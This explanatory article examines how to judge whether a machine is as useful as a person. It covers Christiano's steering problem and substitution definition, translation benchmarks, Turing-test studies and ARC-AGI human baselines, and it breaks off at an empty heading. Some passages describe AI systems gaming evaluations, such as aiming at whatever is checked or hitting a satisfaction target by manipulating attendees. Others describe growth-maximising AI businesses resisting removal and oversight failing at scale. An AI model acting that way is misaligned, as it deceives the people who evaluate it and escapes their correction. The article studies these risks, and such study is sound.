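# How to judge whether a machine is as useful as a human across many tasks

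## What is being compared when a machine is called as useful as a person?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, human parity is the claim that a machine does some piece of work no worse than a person, within a stated tolerance. Everyday claims are looser. People have said that programs that play chess, translate or read X-rays are "human-level" or work "as well as a professional". Such claims are hard to check because they leave out who the human was, what the work was and who decided that it was good.

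A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as translating a contract or organising a conference. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a fixed rule for scoring the answers, and a benchmark score is the resulting number. The reference human is the person or specified group of people whose work the machine has to match.

A machine's usefulness is compared with a person's because usefulness has no unit of its own, as speed has kilometres per hour. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), addressed this difficulty in his 2014 essay *The steering problem*, hosted on Arbital. He argued that researchers can say what it means to predict or plan well, and that a machine with unlimited computing power could already do either. But nobody can say exactly what it means to be as useful as possible, and faster computers would not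 help.

His example is a machine that has to run an academic conference. Its owners could try to list what makes a conference good, but the list would be very long and perhaps impossible to finish. They could have the machine copy successful organisers, but it would then do no better than those organisers, and probably worse unless someone explained which of their habits matter and why. Or they could tell it to maximise their own satisfaction, which they would have to measure. A thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one would lead the machine to design a conference that does well on that evaluation.

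A society that cannot define a good conference can still hire somebody who has run good ones and cares how this one turns out. She can pursue a goal that nobody has stated precisely, and she works without supervision or anyone double-checking her results. The question "How useful is this machine?" can then be replaced with "Would the conference go as well with the machine in charge as with her?" People can sometimes answer that, although the answer depends on who she is.

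### A translator and a translation program

Suppose a hospital employs a translator, Ana, who translates discharge instructions from English into Spanish. These sheets tell patients which pills to take and when to come back. A company offers the hospital a translation program and claims that it is as good as Ana. The company could be basing that claim on quite different findings.

The company may have given Ana and the program the same test and compared their scores. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains that early automatic scoring rules for translation, such as BLEU and chrF, compare a translation's wording with that of an existing human translation. Say the test sentence is "Take one tablet twice a day with food", and the stored translation is "Tome una tableta dos veces al día con comida". Ana writes "Tómese una pastilla dos veces al día con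 alimentos", which means the same. The program writes "Tome una tableta dos veces al mes con comida", which changes "twice a day" to "twice a month". A rule that counted shared words would give Ana six out of nine and the program eight.

Real scoring rules are subtler but have similar blind spots. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) damaged stored translations in seven ways and recorded how the scores changed. When they swapped one name for another (Pablo Picasso for a painter named Vicente Siso), none of the scoring programs that use a stored translation reliably detected the change. Among nine translation systems, which form 36 pairs, the swaps reversed the order of up to 8 pairs.

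Scoring programs that work without a stored translation can choose text in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used such programs, which need only the source text for comparison, to pick the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language checker flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly. Of the 198 that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were not, and 51 of those were in Russian. These translations scored highly because they were fluent, but a hospital that had ordered Kazakh leaflets would have rejected them.

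Benchmarks can be less crude than this. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, professional annotators assessed the output. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 systems and source texts that ran to whole documents. Still, a score from even the best test measures performance only on the texts in that test.

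So the company might instead ask a competent reader to compare Ana's finished sheets with the program's versions. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, made this comparison using 34 instructions issued by a hospital, divided into 148 sections. For Spanish, the machine's translations were non-inferior in some domains, meaning that they were worse than the professionals' by no more than a set margin. For Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, they were consistently worse. This kind of comparison is much closer than a score to what the hospital wants to know, since patients read the sheets, but it leaves out whatever happens before and after a sheet exists.

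That part belongs to the project, which is the whole arrangement of people, tools and steps that uses a worker to accomplish a task. In Ana's project, a nurse writes the instructions, Ana rings the ward when an abbreviation could mean two things, and the finished sheet goes straight to the patient. If the hospital replaces her with the program, other parts of the project have to change. Unless the program can ask about an ambiguous abbreviation, somebody else must catch it. Somebody must also check the result. US health regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex or technical language. A sheet about pills will usually meet at least one of those conditions.

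The hospital therefore buys the program and goes on paying a translator. If Ana needs an hour to translate a sheet and a reviewer needs twenty minutes to check one from the program, the hospital saves forty minutes of skilled work. But if the reviewer has to compare every line with the English and rewrite a good part of it, the check may take the full hour. The hospital then saves no work, although the patients receive sheets as good as before. Slightly worse drafts, on the other hand, may do the project little harm if an editor was going to revise every draft anyway.

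Only the comparison between projects is directly about usefulness. Test scores and side-by-side readings are evidence of usefulness, and the readings are usually the better evidence. Christiano's definition compares projects: roughly, a program is as useful as a person for a task if people can efficiently convert every project that uses the person into one that uses the program, at little extra cost.

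### The human as worker and the human as judge

So far, Ana has been a worker whose performance the program has to match. In these comparisons, people can also be the judges who decide what counts as good performance. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave the two roles to different people. Certified medical interpreters and an AI application translated the same scripted conversations between clinicians and patients, in English and Spanish. Bilingual clinicians then judged the application against the interpreters by rating anonymised recordings of both.

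Comparing a machine with a weaker interpreter makes the test easier to pass, but a different judge can also change the result, even when both workers stay the same. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed that crowd-workers, people who do small paid jobs online, tend to favour literal machine output and mark down human translations that depart from a stored reference. A free but accurate translation therefore loses points with such a panel. Trained evaluators also differ in skill, motivation and leniency. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that on some evaluation tasks, language models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. The agreement was often low, however, so this finding is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it sounds.

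A stored reference translation is one worker's output, but the scoring rule treats it as a judge's verdict and gives higher marks to translations that are closer to it. A program that translates better than the person who wrote the reference gets no credit for the improvement, and may lose marks. This did little harm while machines were plainly worse than people. Kim and colleagues re-examined WMT evaluations in which annotators had marked errors in both the human reference and the machines' output. In 2022 and 2023 the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three, and for English to Spanish it ranked eighth of fifteen.

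Between 19% and 87% of the segments in the human reference translations contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. This wide range probably reflects the annotators and their guidelines as well as the translators, so the figures are not enough to conclude that human translators are now second-rate. They do show that matching the human translation no longer guarantees a good translation.

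Christiano makes the same distinction in his essay when he discusses how a machine might choose its actions. It could do whatever it predicts a particular helpful human would do. Such a machine would never be more useful than the person it copies, and it could be much less useful wherever its predictions were wrong. Or it could choose the option a human overseer would most approve of. The human is then a judge, and the machine's work may be better than anything the judge could have produced, since people can often recognise a better plan than they could have drawn up. But the machine is still limited by how well the judge can tell good work from bad. For this reason some proposals appeal to an idealised judge, a hypothetical person with more time, information or help than any real one has.

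### Why imitation is a different standard

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This tests resemblance to a person, which can conflict with usefulness. A man posing as a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so a machine posing as a man would have to "deliberately introduce mistakes". In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. A machine that gave the right sum at once would lose the game, though it would be more useful for accounting. Another machine could fool every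 interrogator with its conversation and still be unable to keep a ledger. Turing was asking about thinking, and he granted that a machine might fail the game because it thought in a way "very different from what a man does". He held only that this objection would not matter for a machine that played the game well.

Experiments with language models show how far the two standards can diverge. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had students and paid online participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. With minimal instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced the interrogator in 36% of its games. The same model succeeded in 73%, more often than the real people did, when told to play an introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, lacks broad knowledge of the world and speaks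 only American English. The model passed for a person more often with these instructions, but they would have made it useless to Ana's hospital.

Researchers still dispute whether language models pass the Turing test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to Turing's instructions, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) had judges play the game in Finnish, and their 36 games ended with 17 right answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided, close to what guessing would produce. A hospital choosing between Ana and a program doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it doesn't matter to the hospital that the program answers in two seconds and is obviously not Ana.

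### One task and many tasks

Once someone has chosen a reference human, a judge, and how large a difference still counts as parity, judging parity on a single task is largely a matter of collecting enough work and evaluating it. Parity across many tasks is a separate problem that more evidence of this kind will not solve.

Two clinics could look at the results from Martos and colleagues and disagree about whether the machine translates discharge instructions as well as the professionals do, simply because their patients differ. A clinic whose patients nearly all read either English or Spanish might answer "almost", while one that serves many Somali families should answer "no". Translation is also only one of the things a hospital might ask of Ana, who may spend part of her week calming a worried family on the telephone or training a new colleague. Before anyone can call a machine as useful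 as Ana overall, somebody has to decide which of these tasks count, how much each one counts, and whether a gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

Christiano did not try to make those decisions. The Arbital essay defines "as useful" for one task at a time and extends the phrase only informally, to programs that are as useful for "the tasks we care most about".

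## When can a program take a person's place in a project?

Christiano wrote his definition as part of a larger question, which he called the steering problem. Suppose engineers had already built machines that predict, learn and plan as well as a particular person does. Could they use those machines to write a program as useful as that person would be if she wanted to help? Christiano considered the question open even though the machines can, by assumption, think as well as she can, because having machines with a person's abilities is different from having her help.

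### Abilities in a box

Christiano calls the person Hugh. Each of Hugh's abilities becomes a black box, a component that engineers can use without knowing how it works. Cryptographers use the term in much the same way. In *Notions of Black-Box Reductions, Revisited*, a black-box method depends on a component's inputs and outputs but not on its code.

The Arbital essay defines a guarantee for each kind of box. A question-answering box takes a statement, such as that a third party will win the 2016 US presidential election, and returns a probability. It is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A learning box is trained on labelled examples and must predict the next label, on average, at least as well as Hugh would. Another kind of box acts in an environment to collect rewards and must do as well as Hugh could expect to do from the same position.

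Suppose Ana's hospital has a box that answers questions as well as Ana does. Staff can show it a Spanish sentence and ask whether a nurse would approve of it as a translation. But to get a translation, somebody still has to write a program that proposes sentences, chooses what to ask the box and acts on the answers. If that program prints whichever sentence a nurse would be most likely to approve, the hospital will get sheets that please nurses but that some patients may not understand, a problem Ana would have noticed and cared about.

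Christiano saw no immediate way to build a useful assistant, even with a box that could run any algorithm in a single step and so equal Hugh at every precisely stated task. He worried about a world where machines work well only towards exactly defined goals. Companies could probably use human-level boxes to run businesses that maximise growth, and those businesses could displace their competitors if the boxes cost less than people. The businesses might also become very hard to get rid of, even once they served nobody's interests, because they could pay people to protect them or campaign to change policy.

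In a follow-up on Arbital, *The state of the steering problem*, he wrote that the problem seemed much easier than he had anticipated. He thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for a question-answering box, though it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For boxes that learn from rewards, he had only a "superficially plausible" solution and little idea whether it would work. His definition of usefulness doesn't depend on either solution, and anyone can apply it to any worker and any program, however the program was built.

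### The substitution definition

Let X be a task, P a program, and H a black box that stands for Hugh. H might be a simulation of Hugh or a remote connection to the real Hugh. Under Christiano's condition, which can be called the substitution definition, P is as useful as Hugh for X if people can efficiently convert every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P to accomplish X and is not much more expensive.

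In symbols, write A(H) for a project A that uses H. Then P is as useful as Hugh for X when the following holds for every A:

If A(H) accomplishes X, people can efficiently turn A into a project B such that

- B(P) accomplishes X, and
- cost of B(P) ≤ cost of A(H) + t, for each kind of cost.

The Arbital essay limits how much more time, computation, other resources and human labour the new project can use, and how much its side effects can increase. The letter t stands for the permitted increase, which can be a fixed amount or a proportion of the old project's amount, and can differ for each item. Christiano gave no numbers for t, writing only that the new project shouldn't take "much" longer, use "much" more computation, and so on.

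Both the conversion and the resulting project have to be efficient. If Ana's hospital needs two years of consultants to fit the program into its wards, the conversion is inefficient, even if the project runs cheaply afterwards.

The new project only has to accomplish X at a similar cost, and it doesn't have to resemble the old one. The hospital may add a list of approved abbreviations, change the form that nurses fill in, or have the program translate each sheet twice.

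The definition also sets a separate limit for each kind of cost. Taken literally, this means that a program could save the hospital a lot of money and still fail because it took up much more of the nurses' time. A hospital manager might accept that trade, so the definition is stricter here than an ordinary purchasing decision. Side effects belong on the list, though, because if a program sent patients' records to an outside company, nobody would want to say that it had simply taken Ana's place, even if it produced excellent sheets on time and within budget.

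A project may use as many copies of H as it can afford. This removes an advantage that software would otherwise have. One Ana can translate perhaps eight sheets a day, whereas a hospital can run a thousand copies of a program at once. If H could not be copied, even a mediocre program might look like a fair replacement because the project could run so many copies of it. Christiano also assumes that running H takes the same time as consulting the Hugh-level boxes, so P gains no advantage from being built from faster parts. The comparison then depends on how well each of them turns the same abilities into help. An actual hospital can't copy Ana, so its own comparison will favor the program more.

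Copying also widens the range of projects that P has to fit into. A project might have one copy of Hugh translate a sheet, a second translate it back into English without seeing the original, and a third compare the two English versions. If P misreads an abbreviation the same way every time, three copies of P will agree and the mistake will go unnoticed. If the second copy of Hugh would have caught it, P can't replace Hugh in this project, even if P and Hugh do equally well alone.

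In a comment on the 2018 abridgement of the Arbital essay, which Christiano published on the forum LessWrong, Hoagy asked whether Hugh (H), as a black box, can answer questions about how he reached an answer. Hoagy thought that this went against the spirit of a black box, although self-reflection is an important part of what Hugh can do. The two seem compatible, because an explanation is just another output, and people can ask Hugh why he chose a word without looking inside him. If a project relies on such explanations, P will have to supply them too, or the people running the project will have to manage without them.

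In 2014 Christiano defined when P is "as useful" as Hugh, but in the 2018 abridgement he also changed the phrase to "more useful" while keeping the same condition. The older wording fits better because the condition describes being at least as useful. If P were identical to Hugh, every project that uses Hugh could use P unchanged, so Hugh would count as "more useful" than himself. The condition also allows for neither worker being as useful as the other, even on a single task. The program might be too slow to replace Ana in an emergency ward, while Ana might be unable to replace the program in a project that needs every sheet in a rare language she doesn't speak.

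### What "well-motivated" means

In the steering problem, the benchmark for a program is Hugh, a well-motivated human. The program has to be as useful as Hugh, but it doesn't need to want anything itself.

Christiano offers two ways to understand "well-motivated". One uses the ordinary idea of motivation, by which Hugh is well-motivated if he is trying to make the user's project succeed. He may still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a problem, and a program that made the same mistakes just as often could match him.

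The other way avoids mentioning motives. It requires the program to be as useful as Hugh, whoever Hugh is, provided that its boxes are as good as that person's abilities. For example, two translators might be equally skilled, but one cares about the patients and the other is bored. The boxes are equally good in both cases, so the program has to match both translators. Matching the bored one may be easy, but the program must also match the one who cares, and this requirement doesn't depend on a definition of caring. The drawback is that the claim is much larger, since it now covers every possible person as well as every project.

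Motivation matters so much because it affects how much supervision a worker needs. The Arbital essay observes that workers who care only about a reward will do good work only where the employer can verify its quality. They will also aim at whatever the employer evaluates, which is rarely quite what the employer wants. Every project that uses such a worker therefore needs somebody to check the work. If Hugh were like this, a program that needed just as much checking could replace him without any loss. A Hugh who wants the project to succeed makes it possible to run projects in which nobody checks his work, and it is much harder for a program to take his place in those.

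The stakes rise with the number of machine workers. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the interviewer asked Christiano why an AI system whose goals differ from people's would be worse than a really bad employee. Christiano replied that the comparison was fairly apt, but that people should picture ten bad employees for every human, in a society where machines do nearly all the important thinking. An office can tolerate one clerk who works only when watched, but it has no way to watch ten such clerks for each member of staff.

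Hugh's abilities don't have to be human ones, either. Arbital's *Problem*, a post about getting safe AI from a kind of reward-based learning, points out that one can pose the steering problem for abilities that are below the human level in some ways and above it in others. No person can then serve as the benchmark, so someone has to describe a well-motivated AI with those abilities instead. For this case, the post uses a looser standard, under which the system should work towards its owner's interests nearly as effectively as the best goal-directed system that anyone could build from the same abilities.

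### Why every project counts

The phrase "every project" is probably the oddest part of the definition. In the comments on the Arbital abridgement, an anonymous reader asked why Christiano needed it, and whether it would be enough for P to accomplish X too. The reader also wondered what a project was, and whether the phrase was meant to prevent side effects by making P work in a humanlike way.

Christiano replied that this is the typical way to say "more useful than" in computer science. Knowing that a way to use P exists doesn't necessarily help someone who can't find it, so he wanted the definition to guarantee that anyone who can find a way to do X with H can also find a way to do it with P. He added that the statement would be meaningless without a requirement of efficiency.

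A program that can do a task is useful only to people who can find a way to make it do so. Imagine a program that prints whatever a person types. It can produce a perfect Spanish discharge sheet if someone types one in, so it "can accomplish" the task, but only for someone who already has a translator. Demonstrations of real software can mislead in a similar but milder way when the vendor's engineers have spent weeks finding instructions that the hospital's staff would never have found.

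The idea from computer science is called a reduction. One problem reduces to another if a method for solving the second can serve as a component in a method for solving the first. A standard example reduces multiplication to squaring. Suppose a machine can add, subtract, halve and square numbers but can't multiply two different ones. It can still find any product a × b, because

a × b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) ÷ 2.

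For 7 × 5, the machine squares 12, 7 and 5 to get 144, 49 and 25. Then 144 − 49 − 25 = 70, and half of 70 is 35.

A squaring box can now replace the multiplying box in any program. Each multiplication becomes three squarings and a few easy steps. The formula works wherever a multiplication occurs, whether the program calculates taxes or steers a satellite. In Christiano's definition, H corresponds to the multiplying box and P to the squaring box. The projects correspond to the programs that use the boxes, and the conversion corresponds to applying the formula.

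The parallel also explains why efficiency has to be required. Someone could "convert" a multiplying program to use the squaring box by working out 7 × 5 as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 and then squaring a number for no reason. The new program would give the right answer, but we would learn nothing from it about what squaring is good for. Similarly, the hospital could buy the translation program, leave it switched off, and hire a second translator. The sheets would be excellent, so if we ignored the extra cost, we would have to call the program as useful as Ana even though it did nothing.

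A program doesn't have to behave like a person to take a person's place. The squaring box, for example, multiplies very differently from the old box. Judging a replacement across projects limits how much worse off its users can be, but doesn't restrict how it works.

### A claims office

Suppose an assistant at an insurance office decides 100 claims a day. Her manager has trusted her for years. He picks six of the claims and spends five minutes on each, so supervising her takes him 30 minutes a day.

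The office tries a program that gets two claims in every hundred wrong, the same as the assistant, so both would score 98% on a test that counted correct decisions. But the assistant's mistakes are small, and she leaves a note on any claim that puzzles her. The program occasionally adds a zero to a payment, and its mistakes look just like its correct decisions. The manager can't tell which claims are wrong without checking them, so he checks them all. At five minutes each, 100 claims take him 8 hours 20 minutes.

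The manager's supervision has gone from half an hour to more than a working day. That is "much more human labour" by any reasonable meaning of the phrase, so the program fails to replace the assistant in this project, even though it is as accurate as she is and may cost almost nothing to run. The work is also delayed, because even if the manager does nothing but check for seven and a half hours, he gets through only 90 claims, and the backlog grows by ten every day.

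The assistant's own hours can't count as labour in Christiano's sense, even though the office no longer needs them. If they did, a program that did nothing at all, like the paperweight, would pass provided that somebody else could decide the claims in eight hours. Since H is a black box, the natural reading is that Hugh's time belongs to the cost of running H, and that the condition on labour covers the people around him. An employer deciding whether to buy the program should still count the assistant's hours. If she worked eight hours, the old arrangement took 510 minutes of human time, including the manager's half hour, and the new one takes 500, so the office saves ten minutes.

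The manager may still find a better conversion after this failure. Perhaps all the program's dangerous mistakes involve payments above $5,000, and only eight claims a day are that large. The office could hold those eight for review and let the rest through. The manager would then spend 40 minutes a day instead of 30, and there would be a good case that the program is as useful as the assistant. The office would have changed the project to suit the same program, so one clumsy trial is poor evidence that a program can't replace somebody.

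Sampling six claims at random, as he does with the assistant, would let him estimate how often the program goes wrong, but on most days the claim with the extra zero would be among the 94 he hadn't opened.

Claimants may also learn what kind of invoice the program accepts too easily and send more of them, a danger that an accuracy test can't reveal in advance. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post that discusses Christiano's work, argues that a system can be useful and predictable and still be defeated by adversaries more powerful than its builders. Insurance fraudsters are a modest example, but they could cause this problem for an office that replaced its assistant because the program did well on last year's claims.

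Even where checking is affordable at first, it scales badly. The Arbital essay gives three reasons:

- Machines may greatly outnumber the people available to oversee them. Christiano imagines a million humans overseeing a billion or even a trillion human-level machines, which would be between a thousand and a million machines each.
- Machines may act too quickly. Engineers could not approve individual Google searches without making everyone wait.
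- The work may be too hard for the overseer to follow, as if a physics undergraduate had to supervise a team of world-class physicists.

According to the Arbital essay, Christiano concluded that involving humans in every substantive decision was "probably an unacceptable overhead" for projects with many machines and few people. But needing supervision doesn't in itself disqualify a program, because the definition considers how much more supervision the program needs than Hugh did. The manager supervised the assistant too, and Arbital's follow-up post assumes that a modest amount of human labour is available for overseeing AI systems.

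### Difficulties with the definition

Nobody can check every project, because a hospital might use a translator in ways that haven't occurred to anyone yet. One project that cannot be converted is enough to refute the claim that a program is as useful as Ana, but no number of successful conversions can prove it. Suppose a researcher draws 60 projects at random from some large collection and converts them all. If 5% of the collection were impossible to convert, the chance of 60 successes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. So the researcher has decent evidence that fewer than one project in twenty would fail. That evidence applies only to the collection she drew from, and it doesn't show that every project in it can be converted.

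Computer scientists can make claims about every program because they can prove them. The formula for a × b holds for all numbers, so one proof covers every program that will ever multiply. No one has such a formula for a person like Ana. Even in software, a replacement component can fail in a program that worked with the old one, though programmers expect it to work. For example, a component that represents squares can fail in place of one that represents rectangles, even though every square is a rectangle. A program that sets the width to 5 and then the height to 4 should get an area of 20. But the square has to keep its sides equal, so setting the height also changes the width to 4, and the area is 16. Nobody would have found this by testing programs that only read the area.

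The practical remedy is to make a narrower claim. The hospital can list the projects in which it actually uses Ana and ask whether the program can take her place in those. This also keeps an unusual project, such as one in which a translator has to swear an oath in court, from determining the answer. The conclusion will apply to one hospital and may not hold for a nearby clinic.

The definition also covers only projects that somebody could carry out with Hugh. A program might make possible something that no number of copies of Hugh could do, but this would not count in its favor. If it failed in a single project where Hugh succeeds, it would still not be "as useful". This is the right test for deciding whether a program can replace a person, but it would greatly understate the program's total value.

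The word "much" also causes trouble. Suppose the hospital accepts a replacement if it costs at most 20% more. It replaces Ana with one program, that program with another, and so on, and each new supplier shows that its product costs at most 20% more than the one before. After five replacements the cost could be 1.2⁵, or about two and a half, times the cost of Ana, which is plainly unacceptable even though every step was acceptable. Theorists who work with reductions often avoid this by allowing any polynomial increase, meaning roughly one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Two polynomial increases in a row still make a polynomial increase, so a series of acceptable replacements remains acceptable. But that tolerance is far too generous for a hospital budget, where squaring a cost would be ruinous.

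Cost increases compound only when each replacement is compared with the previous one. If a project employs five different people and the hospital replaces each at 20% above that person's cost, the total cost rises by 20%. So the hospital can protect itself by comparing every replacement with Ana and by setting the permitted increase before it looks at any product.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "accomplishes X", because someone must be able to tell whether a project has succeeded. This may be manageable for a discharge sheet, but it is much harder for Christiano's academic conference, which is difficult to describe exactly. He limited his black boxes, for the time being, to abilities whose performance people can define unambiguously, but he put no such limit on X.

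The organisers could write a standard into the task, so that X becomes "hold a conference that 80% of attendees would come to again". That would make success easy to check, but a program could reach 80% by serving a good dinner and inviting only people who always enjoy conferences, whereas a well-motivated Hugh given the same target would understand its purpose.

Comparing the program's conference directly with Hugh's avoids the need for such a target, but the result then depends a lot on who compares them and how much of each conference they can see.

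## Which human is the standard, and under what conditions?

Christiano's Hugh is one particular person, but researchers who test machines rarely use one person as the standard. They recruit some people, give them a test and report a human baseline, which is the score the machine has to match. That baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions.

Suppose Ana's hospital counts how many of 100 translated discharge sheets contain no serious mistake. A bilingual receptionist scores 70, Ana scores 90, the country's best medical translator scores 97, and a team of three translators who check each other's work scores 99. A program that scores 93 does better than the receptionist and Ana but worse than the top translator and the team. The company selling it can truthfully call it better than a professional, even though it is worse than the experts.

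### The average person and the group

A group can score much higher than a typical person on the same test. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, listed a score of 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a "human panel". The panel got 100% because each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

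The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 100% is not any one person's score. ARC Prize also dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel was bound to get 100% on the rest. Even without that filter, a panel would do far better than its average member. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. The average score is 50%, but the chance that fewer than two succeed is only 11 in 1,024, so the panel would be credited with solving about 99% of the puzzles.

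The average isn't a single number either. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at a large pool of candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of them. For the puzzles that stayed in the test, there are several more figures to choose from:

| Way of summarising the human results | Score |
|---|---|
| Average on the 120 puzzles used to rank machines (the forum post's estimate) | 53% or lower |
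| Average that ARC Prize lists | 60% |
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 66% |
| Success rate for each puzzle, averaged over puzzles | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The 66% and the 75% can both be right because different numbers of people tried each puzzle. If two out of two people solve one puzzle and three out of eight solve another, half of the ten attempts succeed, but the two success rates average 69%. The forum post's estimate is lower mainly because it leaves out a large set of easier training puzzles.

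Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the same post. That is higher than every average in the table but lower than the panel's score, so whether the program has reached "human level" depends on which row a reader uses as the standard.

The human standard also rises when it is the majority answer of a group. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the "superhuman" scores of language programs on popular benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, the best programs beat the human baseline on six. For most of the tasks, the baseline was the majority answer of several people, but for one it was the average of individual scores.

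If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. A program that is right 90% of the time is therefore more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their majority vote. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually helps less than this.

### Recruitment and pay

Declerck and colleagues thought that several of the SuperGLUE human baselines were too low, even though voting should have made them hard to beat. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, while workers on some other tasks earned $23.75. On another task, for which pay was not reported, the human answers were wrong 18.2% of the time, although each question had only two possible answers. Declerck and colleagues suspected that poor pay had led to careless work, but they did not test this by paying people more.

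The people also answered far fewer questions than the programs. On one task they answered 100, about 3% of the full test, so few that a gap of three points could easily be luck. On six of the tasks, selection raised the human scores. Workers could take the main test only if they had done at least as well as the median worker in training, so "human performance" on those tasks meant the performance of the better half of applicants.

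Recruitment doesn't always matter this much. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' scores and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, so programmers might have done no better on those puzzles than waiters. On a translation test, we would expect participants' backgrounds to affect their scores.

How people are paid can matter as well as how much. ARC-AGI-2's participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to the forum post, this bonus rewards people for abandoning hard puzzles. People typically needed about two minutes for a puzzle they solved, so someone who spent ten minutes on a hard one might earn $5, but could earn $20 by solving four easy ones in the same time. Most participants worked through the puzzles in order, so it is unclear how many gave up early for this reason.

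### When nobody tests a person

Some human baselines are assumptions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) includes a chart comparing people and machines on several benchmarks. For two of these, it sets the human score at 100% because the benchmarks' designers had chosen tasks that people routinely do. One simulates a software company, where the best AI agents completed about 30% of the tasks unaided. The other covers household chores, where robots succeeded at 12%.

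The assumption is probably close to true for chores, where the gap is so wide that a few points would not change the conclusion. It is riskier for office work, and it can be badly wrong even when a designer has good reason to think people can do the tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Its designers kept only games that people had beaten. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public and concludes that people can solve 100% of the games. But in the 25 games with published results, people won only 145 of their 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, all ten players won, while in another only two of fourteen did.

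A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it needs compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine finishes in *a* moves, it earns (*h* ÷ *a*)² of the credit, with a cap on what it can gain by using fewer moves than the baseline. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's move count as *h*, then switched to the median player's. If the second-best player needed 10 moves, the median player 16 and the machine 20, the machine would earn 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one. The actual change, together with another adjustment, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

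The median covers only the players who finished the level. In the game that two of fourteen people beat, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, far short of the "human baseline".

### Time and tools

The time allowed for a task can determine whether humans or machines do better. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for each problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A report that gave only one of these results would mislead readers about who was better at research.

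Tools can have a similar effect. In another study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. In practice, a general practitioner would look things up and probably refer such a patient to a specialist. The study shows that the system outperformed generalists working alone from memory, but not how it compares with ordinary medical care.

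The machine's test conditions matter as much as the human's. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carried forward the notes that Astra chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

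The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than with the first harness at maximum effort.

A score near 100% means that, on nearly every level, Astra needed about as many moves as the median successful player, or fewer. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra's result with the second harness, where it used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the first harness, Astra fell well short of the baseline but still scored higher than OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester. That comparison is rough because Astra played a harder set of games, on which the testers would probably have scored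 lower too.

It is easy to compare scores from different setups by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That was still a very large improvement, but part of the gain that outlets attributed to the model came from its harness.

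### Performance and competence

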